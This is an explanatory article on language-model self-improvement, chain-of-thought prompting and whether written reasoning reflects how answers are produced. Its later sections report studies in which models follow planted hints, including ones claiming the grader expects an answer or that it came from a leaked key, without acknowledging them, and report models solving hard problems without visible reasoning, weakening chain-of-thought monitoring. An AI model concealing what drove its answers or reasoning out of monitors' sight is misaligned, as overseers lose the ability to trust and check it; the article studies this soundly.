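# Self-directed problem solving in large language models: what self-written reasoning and self-generated training data show about autonomy

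## The parts of a learning loop and who supplies each

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since 2022, researchers have had them write out their reasoning, train on their own solutions, make up their own practice problems and carry out parts of AI research.

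Much of this work is called self-improvement, but uses of the term differ in how much the model must supply itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey, applies it to any training process that runs in repeated rounds without people labelling or correcting along the way, even if a second model or a checking program supplies the verdicts. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studies a much stricter case, in which the model in training must produce every solution, verdict and piece of feedback. A system that meets the looser definition may owe most of its progress to an answer key that somebody else wrote, so it helps to ask who supplied each part of the process.

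### What a language model does

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program then samples one (draws it at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, write the step as o(t+1) = M(q, {o(0), …, o(t)}), where the model M takes the question q and the output so far and returns the next token. Repeating this step produces the whole answer, including the working. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

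In a school arithmetic problem, 50 pupils are going on a trip in minibuses that seat 12, and the task is to find how many minibuses they need. Four minibuses seat 48, so the answer is 5. A weak model may divide 50 by 12, get 4.17 and round down. Suppose it answers 4 in six out of ten tries and 5 in the other four.

Adding "remember that every pupil needs a seat" to the prompt, the text that the model receives, may well produce the answer 5 every time. The hint does not change the model, so anyone who leaves it out will again get 4 in six tries out of ten. Training changes the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. Pre-training on vast and varied data produces a base model. Fine-tuning then adjusts it further, either with examples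 to imitate or with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A model that had learned from enough rounding problems would answer 5 without the hint.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed however many people use it, but researchers are working on exceptions. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, presents a method for updating a subset of the weights while the model is in use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) described a model by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that adjusts its own weights, which they tested by giving it a broken version to repair. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) uses as its criterion whether a system writes what it encounters during use back into itself, so that it affects later answers. Both a change of weights and a notes file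 meet that criterion, and a chatbot that keeps such a file can improve even though its underlying model is unchanged.

### Five parts, three possible suppliers

Solving problems, or learning from them, involves a goal that defines what counts as better, a task, an attempt at the task, a check on the attempt, and an update, which is whatever changes because of the check. The update may be a revised answer if the model is only solving a problem, but if the model is learning, the update is a change to its weights or to the software around it. For the minibus problem, each part could come from a person, an external program or the model.

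| Part | From a person | From an external program | From the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A teacher wants correct answers to problems about grouping | A scheduler switches the target to short correct answers once accuracy passes 90% | The model drops accuracy and sets out to write clearer explanations |
| Task | A teacher writes the minibus problem | A script fills a template with random numbers of pupils and seats | The model makes up a similar problem about lifts |
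| Attempt | A teacher writes a worked solution for the model to imitate | A calculator divides and rounds up | The model writes out steps and an answer |
| Check | A teacher marks the answer | A script compares the answer with a stored 5 | The model rereads the solution and returns a verdict |
| Update | An engineer picks the solutions to train on | A training script raises the probability of every solution that passed | The model writes the examples for its own next round of training |

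The columns overlap. A person wrote the scheduler's rule, so when a program supplies a goal, that goal usually comes indirectly from a person. A program always calculates the weight updates, but who decides what goes into them varies.

An attempt can also easily pass the check without meeting the goal. The teacher wants pupils (or models) to understand why a remainder means another minibus is needed. The script checks only the final number, so it passes an attempt that rounds 4.17 up to 5 for no reason, and training then makes such attempts more likely.

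A model can supply the task, the attempt, the check and much of the update while a person still sets the goal. This is autonomy in means, or choosing how to pursue a goal, as distinct from autonomy in ends, or choosing the goal itself. A model told to get better at arithmetic that decides to practise on problems about lifts and ferries has chosen means, since its practice targets all trace back to the instruction. If it gave up arithmetic for chess because it rated chess as more worthwhile, it would have chosen an end. AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools with little supervision, mostly have autonomy in means; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users often specify the agents' goals in ordinary language. Long unsupervised runs are not evidence of autonomy in ends, and neither is a high place on a scale of automation levels for AI research, which grades how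 much of the work AI carries out. Autonomy in ends also does not require much competence, since a program that picks its aims at random has some of it even if it can do almost nothing to achieve them.

### When the model does its own checking

Of the five parts, researchers most want the model to supply the check, because answer keys and expert markers are expensive and may not exist for hard enough problems. A simple method is the majority vote, which samples many answers to one question and takes the most common. The winner can then serve as a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct because the model itself produced or preferred it. Training on this label makes the most common answer more frequent, whether or not it is right. On the minibus problem, the vote returns 4, which is wrong, so training reinforces the mistake. On a question where the right answer leads six to four,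 the same procedure improves the model.

Asking the model to judge each attempt can do better, provided it judges answers better than it produces them. This advantage is usually called the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average quality of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting by its own verdicts, minus the average quality before. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts at the minibus problem are right, and the model approves 50, of which 30 are right. Keeping only those 50 raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points.

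Song and colleagues' definition is stricter than a plain comparison of two scores, because a positive gap means that the filtering helped. Pang and colleagues asked language models of three sizes to write a sentence using a set of given words, and then to say whether the sentence had used them all. The smallest model wrote acceptable sentences 27% of the time and judged them correctly 42% of the time; the largest scored 60% and 66%. They conclude that evaluating is simpler than generating. But the judging question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%, and the smallest model's 42% doesn't show that its judgments are usable.

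Measured that way, the gap depends on the task. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found it below one point for every model they tried, presumably because a model that lacks a fact cannot recognise it either. Most models also had a negligible gap on small sudoku puzzles, even though these are far easier to check than to solve. However, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own assessments of them added 17 points.

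In a closed loop, the model being trained produces every solution, verdict and piece of feedback itself, though people still supply the goal and the problems. Qi and colleagues compared a closed loop with oracle supervision, where verdicts come from known correct answers, using logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Google's Gemma model with 4 billion parameters started at 31.0% and reached 40.7% after one round of training on its own verdicts, or 46.6% after one round with the answer key. Only the source of the verdicts differed, so the answer key added roughly six points. The gap was much smaller for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma that commented on and revised its solutions over several turns, which reached 52.8% in the closed loop and 53.6% with the key.

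### Five tests for self-improvement

A higher score after some intervention can mean several things, and five tests help to tell them apart.

The gain should remain when the prompt is removed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this by training a model on twenty facts, one after another, and then asking questions without showing it the facts, so any gain from the training must come from the weights. For comparison, the original model gets the same questions with the relevant fact in the prompt. The test can also reveal gains that the training didn't target. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model practised revising its solutions in response to comments from a separate verifier. Its first-attempt accuracy without the verifier rose by roughly 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement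 learning had already stopped helping. The reward came from known answers, so the model passed this test without being in a closed loop.

The gain should also exceed what repeated sampling of the starting model already reached. The measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and computing

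pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no correct sample.

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 2 of 100 samples, so its pass@1 is 2%. A batch of 64 drawn from those samples misses both correct ones only if both are among the 36 left out. The probability of that is 36/100 × 35/99, or about 13%, so pass@64 is about 87%. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula, 1 − 0.98^64, which gives 73% here, is biased and on average too low. Suppose training then lifts pass@1 on this problem to 60%. The starting model already found a correct answer in most batches of 64, so the training may have added no new ability here and only made a rare success common. Researchers call this elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already had.

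Elicitation is still very useful to anyone who lacks an answer key. Chen and colleagues tested a programming model that solved 37.7% of its problems with one sample and 77.5% when the problems' own test programs were used to select from a hundred samples. It solved 44.5% when the selected sample was instead the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. This method, which uses no outside check, therefore gained only 6.8 of the 39.8 points that a hundred samples could add.

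Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the test to models trained by reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers. The trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. A model that tries often enough will hit some right answers by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, for 25 school arithmetic questions that the base model rarely got right. At least one chain was valid for 24 of the 25 questions.

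*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for agents that use tools, with the trained agent's lead over its base model widening as the number of samples grew. Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many samples the base model is allowed, because even random typing would eventually solve every problem given enough samples. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) sets a realistic limit on samples and keeps only problems that the base model never solves within it, so solving one after training may show a new ability.

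Gains may not carry over to new kinds of task. Qi and colleagues trained models on puzzles with two or three islanders and tested them on harder versions with up to eight. On the hardest group, with six to eight islanders, the smaller Gemma model improved from 10.3% to 17.5% in a closed loop. On general reasoning benchmarks, they found modest gains and sometimes losses. A gain can also reflect something narrower than skill at the original task. In one experiment by Song and colleagues, part of the improvement came from models learning to put the final answer in the format that the marking script searched for.

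Self-improvement should continue over several rounds, and Yang and colleagues include this in their definition. Closed loops have done poorly on this requirement so far. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the generation-verification gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds for both large and small models. Answers also became less varied, with pass@k at large k falling from round to round. With the smaller Gemma model, the best settings Qi and colleagues found gave 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after one, two and three rounds. Following the first round with one round that used the answer key gave 53.2%.

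The hardest test is whether the improved system is better at improving, which is what people mean by recursive self-improvement. A rising score cannot establish this, because the score also rises when a system improves at a steady rate. A fair trial would give the old and new versions the same model to improve, with the same data and computing power, and compare the gains. The Gemma experiments offer a little evidence on each side. After one round of training on its own verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter model also judged solutions more accurately. This gave it a better check for the second round, but that round still added less than the first.

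## Chain-of-thought prompting: writing out steps on request

Language models of 2021 could write fluent text and short programs, but they struggled to add long numbers. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering, which helped greatly on tasks from long addition to predicting what a program does when it runs. This training needs many examples with every step written out, but within weeks a team at Google reported that a few such examples in the prompt could be enough.

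### From eight worked examples to one sentence

A common way to prompt a model is to put a few solved questions before the new one, so that it continues the pattern. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight solved questions by hand and compared two versions, one with only the final answers and one with working before each answer. In their opening illustration, the solved question is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. The new question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Slightly shortened, the answers are:

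| | Answer given in the prompt (tennis balls) | Answer the model wrote (apples) |
|---|---|---|
| Without steps | The answer is 11. | The answer is 27. |
| With steps | Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. | 23 − 20 = 3 apples left. With 6 more, 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

They tried this on five families of models from Google and OpenAI, with benchmarks for arithmetic, common sense and the manipulation of symbols. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words, the percentages of correct answers included these:

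| Model | Parameters | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous best score of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on math word problems and paired with a verifier. The smallest models got slightly worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that writing out steps helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM they tested tripled its score. Steps also did little for easy questions. For example, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% on single-operation problems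 with or without them.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let it continue. A script then fed the resulting text back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final number. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. With the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, it rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Small models again gained little, and the sentence did not improve accuracy on two sets of commonsense questions.

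Eight examples with steps still did better than the one general sentence, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples without steps reached only 33.8% and 15.6%, far below the results with the sentence. The examples also had to suit the task. When the worked examples came from a commonsense quiz, the MultiArith score was 27.0%.

Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen openings for a model's answers on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as "Let's think step by step", while "Let's think" scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8% and "It's a beautiful day" 13.1%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that finds an opening automatically. It collected solutions a model had written after Kojima's sentence, discarded those with wrong answers, and searched for the opening that made the model most likely to produce the remaining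 solutions. The opening it found starts with "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the aim is to get the answer right. This raised the scores to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K. The search still relied on an answer key to decide which solutions to keep.

### Why written steps help

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in one pass. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Once the model has written the "3" in the apple problem, it only has to add 6. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the effect as extra serial computation.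 The network's depth bounds this computation when no steps are written, and writing T steps raises the bound to T.

Tracking five cups as someone swaps them is a serial task, because the effect of each swap depends on where the cups were before it. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this task and on two others that probably have no parallel shortcut. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but otherwise needed many layers or failed altogether.

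Theorists have worked out how much the steps add as the length n of the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve after writing t tokens, then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

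TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

So a transformer can imitate t steps of the machine by writing t tokens, and the machine can imitate the transformer without taking vastly longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this and related results.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates |
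| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs also show how text can serve as memory. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time. A transformer has no tape, but it can write each move and symbol as tokens. To find out what is in the current cell, it adds up the moves so far to get its position, looks back for the last time it was at that position, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

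These results assume a simplified attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that looks up earlier tokens) and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. Most mathematicians believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but this has not been proved. More importantly, the theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking the theory to real trained models a central challenge for the field. The apple problem has only two operations, and a network as deep as PaLM probably has enough layers to do both in one pass. Lack of depth is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason such models failed on school arithmetic.

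Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for why written steps help, using the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. When the model wrote a row of dots as long as the needed equation before answering, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with full steps. More tokens alone didn't help, which fits the theory, since identical dots record no result for later passes to build on. Writing the steps after the answer gave 6.1%, so the prompt was not simply helping the model recall relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%. In one problem, a table tennis player scores 4 points in the first half and 25% more in the second. When asked for an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. When it wrote the steps in words, it first worked out that the second half brought 5 points, then added the two halves to get 9. These results don't show whether the steps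 a model displays are the ones that produce its answer.

### What the model already had

A model that solves four times as many problems after the word "First," must already have had most of the ability, because the word contains no arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) looked for that ability directly by giving base models only a question, without asking for steps. The usual method, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token each time. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and had the model continue greedily from each.

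Researchers asked Google's PaLM-2 Large for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. Starting from its most likely first token, the model answered $60, and several other openings led to the same answer. The tenth opening began "We can calculate", worked out the full price and the discount, and reached the correct answer of $64. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the same model answered odd, but one alternative opening produced "1964, an even year".

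A majority vote would have chosen 60 for the glasses, so Wang and Zhou picked out the good continuations by the model's confidence in its final answer. For each token of that answer they took the probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up, and averaged the differences:

Δ = (1/|answer|) Σ [p(first choice) − p(second choice)].

For the glasses problem, Δ was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for the answer with written steps. Choosing the continuation with the highest Δ raised PaLM-2 Large's score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, without using an answer key. A version that Google had fine-tuned on instructions and worked solutions scored only slightly higher with greedy decoding, at 67.8%. Random sampling with a vote over ten answers reached 40.6%, because the first token nearly always led straight to an answer.

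By the standard of pass@k, chain-of-thought prompting is elicitation, because correct solutions were already among the base model's likely outputs and a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" mainly makes the model more likely to produce them. The prompt is effective, raising PaLM-2 Large's score to 75.1%. Wang and Zhou suggest that the model may have answered too soon by default because its training text consisted mostly of easier questions.

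Elicitation does not fully explain why chain-of-thought prompting works. When Wang and Zhou made up artificial puzzles of increasing length, correct working became rare among the model's alternative outputs once a problem needed three or more steps. For a coin that people may or may not flip, their method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two rounds but only from 48% to 55% with four. In long sums, the model tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. On such tasks, worked examples also supply a procedure for the model to copy, such as noting the state of the coin after every round. In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed to write examples that worked, but a third wrote examples that led the same model to solve the task perfectly, so the method that made the difference came from a person.

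### Reasoning without being asked

The request for steps has since become largely unnecessary. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes this to training data rich in worked solutions, which leads recent models to write out steps even without being asked. Reinforcement learning can also make long reasoning the default. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model size needed has been shrinking as developers fine-tune for chains of thought. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models with at most 35 billion parameters. The third of the models that benefited most gained about 69 percentage points on GSM8K when asked for steps rather than for the answer alone.

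It is now hard to stop models from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues forbade any working "under any circumstances", the 29 models still wrote more than a few words in a third of their answers. This makes the benefit of writing out steps hard to measure, because some of the supposedly direct answers already contain them. The researchers therefore also tested forced short answers, which they started for the model and cut off after 16 tokens. With its reasoning mode switched off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher on competition maths problems with chain-of-thought prompting than with requested short answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones. The 2022 results of Wei and colleagues are probably less distorted, because their comparison prompts contained examples with bare answers. In the 2026 experiments, such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7%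 to 4.0%.

Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer turn off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. OpenAI instead offers an effort setting, whose levels vary by model, so a user of GPT-6.2 Astra can ask for less reasoning to get a faster and cheaper answer.

### Whether writing steps is self-direction

A model that writes its own steps, and does so against instructions, can look as if it is directing itself, and this is partly right. The prompt "Let's think step by step" does not specify the steps, so the model chooses how to break up the problem, which gives it a small amount of autonomy over how it solves the problem. Recent models also adjust to the task. Ariel and colleagues found that these models were more likely to write at length on questions that other models got wrong.

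But a habit left by training would look much the same. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode disabled, still wrote out visible reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across the models studied, reasoning was rarest on yes-or-no questions and most common on open-ended ones, and the answer format predicted reasoning better than whether thinking mode was on. Firmer instructions to give only the answer reduced the reasoning but also lowered accuracy on open-ended tasks by about 15 points. The habit is useful, but these results don't suggest that the models reason in pursuit of their own aims.

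In the 2022 experiments, people set the goal of a correct final answer, took the problems from existing benchmarks and checked the results against an answer key. The model only produced the attempted solutions, and it was poor at detecting its own errors. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found serious errors of understanding or coherence in 54% of them, but the model still gave an answer. Kojima and colleagues found that their model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept writing unnecessary steps and changed it to a wrong one.

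Wei and colleagues also did not fine-tune any of their models, so writing thousands of worked solutions left PaLM's weights unchanged. Without the reasoning steps in the prompt's examples, PaLM would again have scored 17.9% on GSM8K.

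## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can write sensible steps and still get its answer some other way. It may have settled on an answer before writing anything, or picked one up from the prompt. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. Nobody can yet fully trace that process inside a large network, so most experiments change the prompt or the steps and check whether the answer changes.

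A chain of thought can fail by leaving out something that influenced the answer, or by having no influence on the answer. Either failure can occur without the other. For example, a misleading prompt may lead a model to write a bad argument, which then leads it to a bad answer. The argument produced the answer but never mentions the prompt's influence.

### Biased prompts and damaged steps

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one version, they gave the models solved multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always (A), then asked a new question. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The models' answers moved towards the favoured option, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The explanations argued for the wrong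 option on other grounds and did not mention the pattern or the suggestion.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the written steps influenced the answer by altering them. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one test, they cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. In another, they had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the chat model continue from there.

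One question concerned an invented people, the Huhulians. Of these, 30% own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly answered 7.2%. When the inserted mistake turned 24% into 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Here the steps clearly mattered, but on other benchmarks they often did not:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) | Effect of cutting the steps | Effect of adding a mistake |
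|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra in words) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The last two columns show roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or altered the chain. How much the steps influenced the answers does not match how much they improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered it.

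A model that notices the inserted mistake and corrects it will keep its original answer, so in this test good reasoning can look like ignoring the steps. A changed answer can also come from copying the mistake rather than reasoning from it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes similar tests on newer reasoning models, which often copied a planted wrong final value. Removing the last part of the reasoning generally did less damage, possibly because the models could finish the calculation without writing it out.

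Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight benchmarks, writing steps changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. A model that can already do a sum without written steps relies little on the steps it writes. When the researchers tested sums with 2 to 16 numbers, the models relied less on written steps if the sums were easier or the model was larger.

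### Computing with meaningless tokens

Lanham and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy when they replaced the steps with dots, just as rows of dots had not helped LaMDA. When they had a model reword the steps, accuracy stayed almost the same, so the exact wording probably did not contain hidden information.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that dots can help a model that has learned to use them. They trained a small transformer (34 million parameters, four layers) from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of numbers and must decide whether it contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 and so do the second digits.

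A written solution lists the sum of every pair, which leaves only the search for a third number that completes one of them. With dots in place of these sums, the network can do the same work internally:

1. At each dot, one layer adds up a different pair of numbers.
2. The next layer checks whether a third number brings that pair to zero.
3. At the final token, the network looks back over the dots for a match.

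On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Models trained to answer immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as many steps. Pfau and colleagues also froze all but the last layer of a trained model and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, so the network had stored useful results at the dot positions.

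The dots can help with this puzzle because the pair sums do not depend on one another, so the network can calculate them all at once, but dots cannot help with a long series of dependent operations. The models also learned to use the dots only when trained on a mixture of dots and written pair sums. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the puzzle, no better than immediate answers, and adding ordinary step-by-step solutions did not help. The experiment shows that a transformer can do useful computation while writing meaningless text, but it gives little reason to think that the chatbots of 2024 did so.

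### Planted hints in reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering, so these models seemed likely to mention more of what influenced their answers. In 2025, Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. For the minibus problem, such a hint might be "a professor thinks the answer is 4". When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length did not indicate how complete it was.

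Older models were worse at mentioning the cues that changed their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) covers seven kinds of cue. For one kind, R1 mentioned the cue in 59.4% of the answers the cue had changed, compared with 6.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. For another kind, neither model ever mentioned the cue.

Young repeated Anthropic's experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint written into the prompt changed the answer to the one it suggested. A judge model decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. The kind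 of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | Chains that acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4 |

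The lowest figure may be partly an artefact. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only 650 answers in nearly 6,000 runs, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. Some models might have switched to the hinted option anyway, in which case they had no influence to acknowledge.

The percentages also depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. When Young used keyword rules and a panel of three judge models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, so it makes little sense to quote a single rate as a property of reasoning models. Still, every version of the test found many answers whose reasoning omitted an important cause.

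People who read only a model's final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning sections but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

A good objection to these experiments is that they use an easy task. Copying a hint takes hardly any computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. When a problem needs more dependent operations than the network can carry out in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, which makes the text a much more trustworthy record of the work. The results on AQuA and the long sums fit this argument, as does the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains typically make misbehaviour easier to detect. However, Anthropic's longer chains were less complete than its shorter ones.

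*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring models' written reasoning on similarly practical grounds. Monitoring can reveal an intention to misbehave, even if it misses some cases. But the paper warns that monitoring may not remain effective. How much protection a task's difficulty offers depends on what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

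### Hard problems without visible reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured how difficult a maths problem models could solve without written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that by late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. These times are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the models ran.

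Four years earlier, the largest PaLM model needed written steps to solve most school maths problems, so the range of problems that models can solve without them has grown considerably. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats models' reliance on written steps as one of several weakening safeguards. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these safeguards are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

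Much of the change appears to come from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without written steps to lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Text on the internet often gives a result without the working, and a model has to do some of that working internally to predict the result well. This is one plausible reason why lower perplexity goes with more internal reasoning. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link.

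OpenAI's researchers say some changes to the architecture also help. The forum post mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends each token through the same layers several times. If so, it can carry out more operations that depend on earlier results before it writes anything.

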